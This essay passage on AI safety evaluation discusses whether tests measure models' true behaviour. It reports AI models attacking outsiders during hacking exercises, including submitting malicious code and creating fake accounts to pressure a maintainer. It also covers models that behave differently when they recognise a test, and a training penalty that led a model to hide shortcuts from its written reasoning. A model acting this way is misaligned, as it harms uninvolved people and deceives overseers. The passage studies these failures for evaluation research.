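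Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the shift but didn't remove it, so the habit of choosing high numbers, which Meyer and colleagues found, can't explain all of it. The models may have imitated the flattering answers that people give in such surveys, or developers may have trained them to sound pleasant, so the shift doesn't show that the models wanted to make a good impression.

For safety, it matters more whether models also act differently when they recognise a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious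 code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. An evaluator who relied on its answers would have wrongly predicted that it would stop.

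The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Each exercise had a permitted target and gave the model a chance to attack somebody else. They ran eight models several times on each exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
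| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult, so GPT-5.5 might attack if the attack were easier.

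The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. They also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits, much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

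A simple calculation shows what it would take for recognition to explain everything. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. If it recognises the test in a share a of the runs, then

0.003 = (1 − a) × 0.60,

which gives a = 0.995. It would have to recognise 199 tests out of 200. If evaluators could find a fair number of runs in which Mythos 5.1 didn't recognise the test and still didn't attack, better training would be the more likely explanation.

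Such runs are hard to find, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included testing alignment, though the question itself may have prompted some of that recognition. Recognition doesn't always increase from one model to the next. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated research work at an AI company, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than the older Sonnet 4.5.

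A model's suspicion that a scenario is fake can also make it look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt, in which case the 32% in the table overstates the danger. But evaluators can't dismiss attacks for this reason, since Mythos 5 also described the real maintainer in the original incident as simulated.

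### A penalty on the wrong indicator

An accident at Google shows how a good indicator can fail once it affects training. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task. For example, a program might pass its tests by recognising them. Google penalises models for shortcuts during training. In one small run, which did not contribute to any released model, it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

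A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and training encourages whichever works. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

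Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% increase means it took 126 at the end. It then mentioned 89 and left out 11 at the start, and mentioned 80 and left out 46 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, but someone who only counted the words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

After Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run and a comparison Google made afterwards. A critical forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes a similar accident in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. Evaluators have reason to worry, because AISI also had to rely on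 written reasoning to find out how often models suspected a test.

### Doesn't physical measurement disturb things too?

A cold thermometer cools the water it measures. Suppose it starts at 20 °C and needs 2 joules of heat to warm by one degree, and we put it into two teaspoons of water at 80 °C, which need about 40. The two settle at

(40 × 80 + 2 × 20) / 42 ≈ 77.1 °C,

so the reading is almost three degrees too low. A tyre gauge likewise lets out a little air, and in quantum physics some disturbance is unavoidable.

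We can correct for the heat a thermometer takes from the water. The thermometer gained about 114 joules, so the water lost 114 joules and was about 2.9 degrees warmer before the measurement. We could also reduce the error by using a smaller thermometer. The error doesn't depend on whether the owner of the water hopes for a high or low reading. Even in quantum physics, theory describes how measuring one quantity affects another. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much less a chatbot attacks when it recognises a test, and a formula that worked for one version may not work for the next.

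Whether a test changes what it measures depends on more than whether the attribute is physical or social. Laboratories measure nitrogen oxides in exhaust gas accurately. Yet Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel, and turned up the pollution controls while it lasted. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. The instruments worked, but the test results didn't predict emissions on the road, because the company had a reason to want low readings and had built cars that could respond to being tested. The makers of AI systems also want good scores, and the systems can respond to a test without anyone having programmed them to.

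### Remedies and their limits

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Evaluators can similarly study what chatbots do in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise and no need to infer behaviour in one setting from behaviour in another. However, they must respect users' privacy, they can't study a version that nobody uses yet, and they will find a serious failure only after it has happened. Models also sometimes suspect a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happens in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

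Searching records on a large scale is possible but easy to get wrong. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring if Claude is good at spotting misconduct by Claude, which is itself a question of validity.

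New test items are the best remedy for leaked ones, as the arithmetic study showed. They take more work than reusing old items because someone has to write them and check that they are as hard as the old ones. They also don't stay new for long, since an evaluator usually has to send them to a company's computers to test its model. Publishing every item, as the paper on item-level data recommends, lets outsiders find faulty questions but makes leaks more likely. An evaluator could publish each set once the next one replaces it. These measures don't help with a model that recognises tests by their style.

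To find out whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, evaluators can try to change that recognition and leave everything else alone. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to awareness of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An experiment like this can show that recognition affects a score, which counting a model's remarks about being tested can't, but it depends on having found the right patterns.

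Comparing several different kinds of indicators helps with all of these problems, as long as no single trick improves them all. Google could see that something was wrong because it checked the solutions as well as the words in the reasoning. If the penalty had applied to every sign it checked, the model might have learned to hide all of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. This means Google has one less way to correct a model, but it can still use the reasoning to check the model's behaviour.

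Keeping an indicator out of training doesn't protect it completely. If a developer trains 25 versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning mentions the fewest shortcuts, that version may take the fewest shortcuts, or it may mention a smaller share of the shortcuts it takes.
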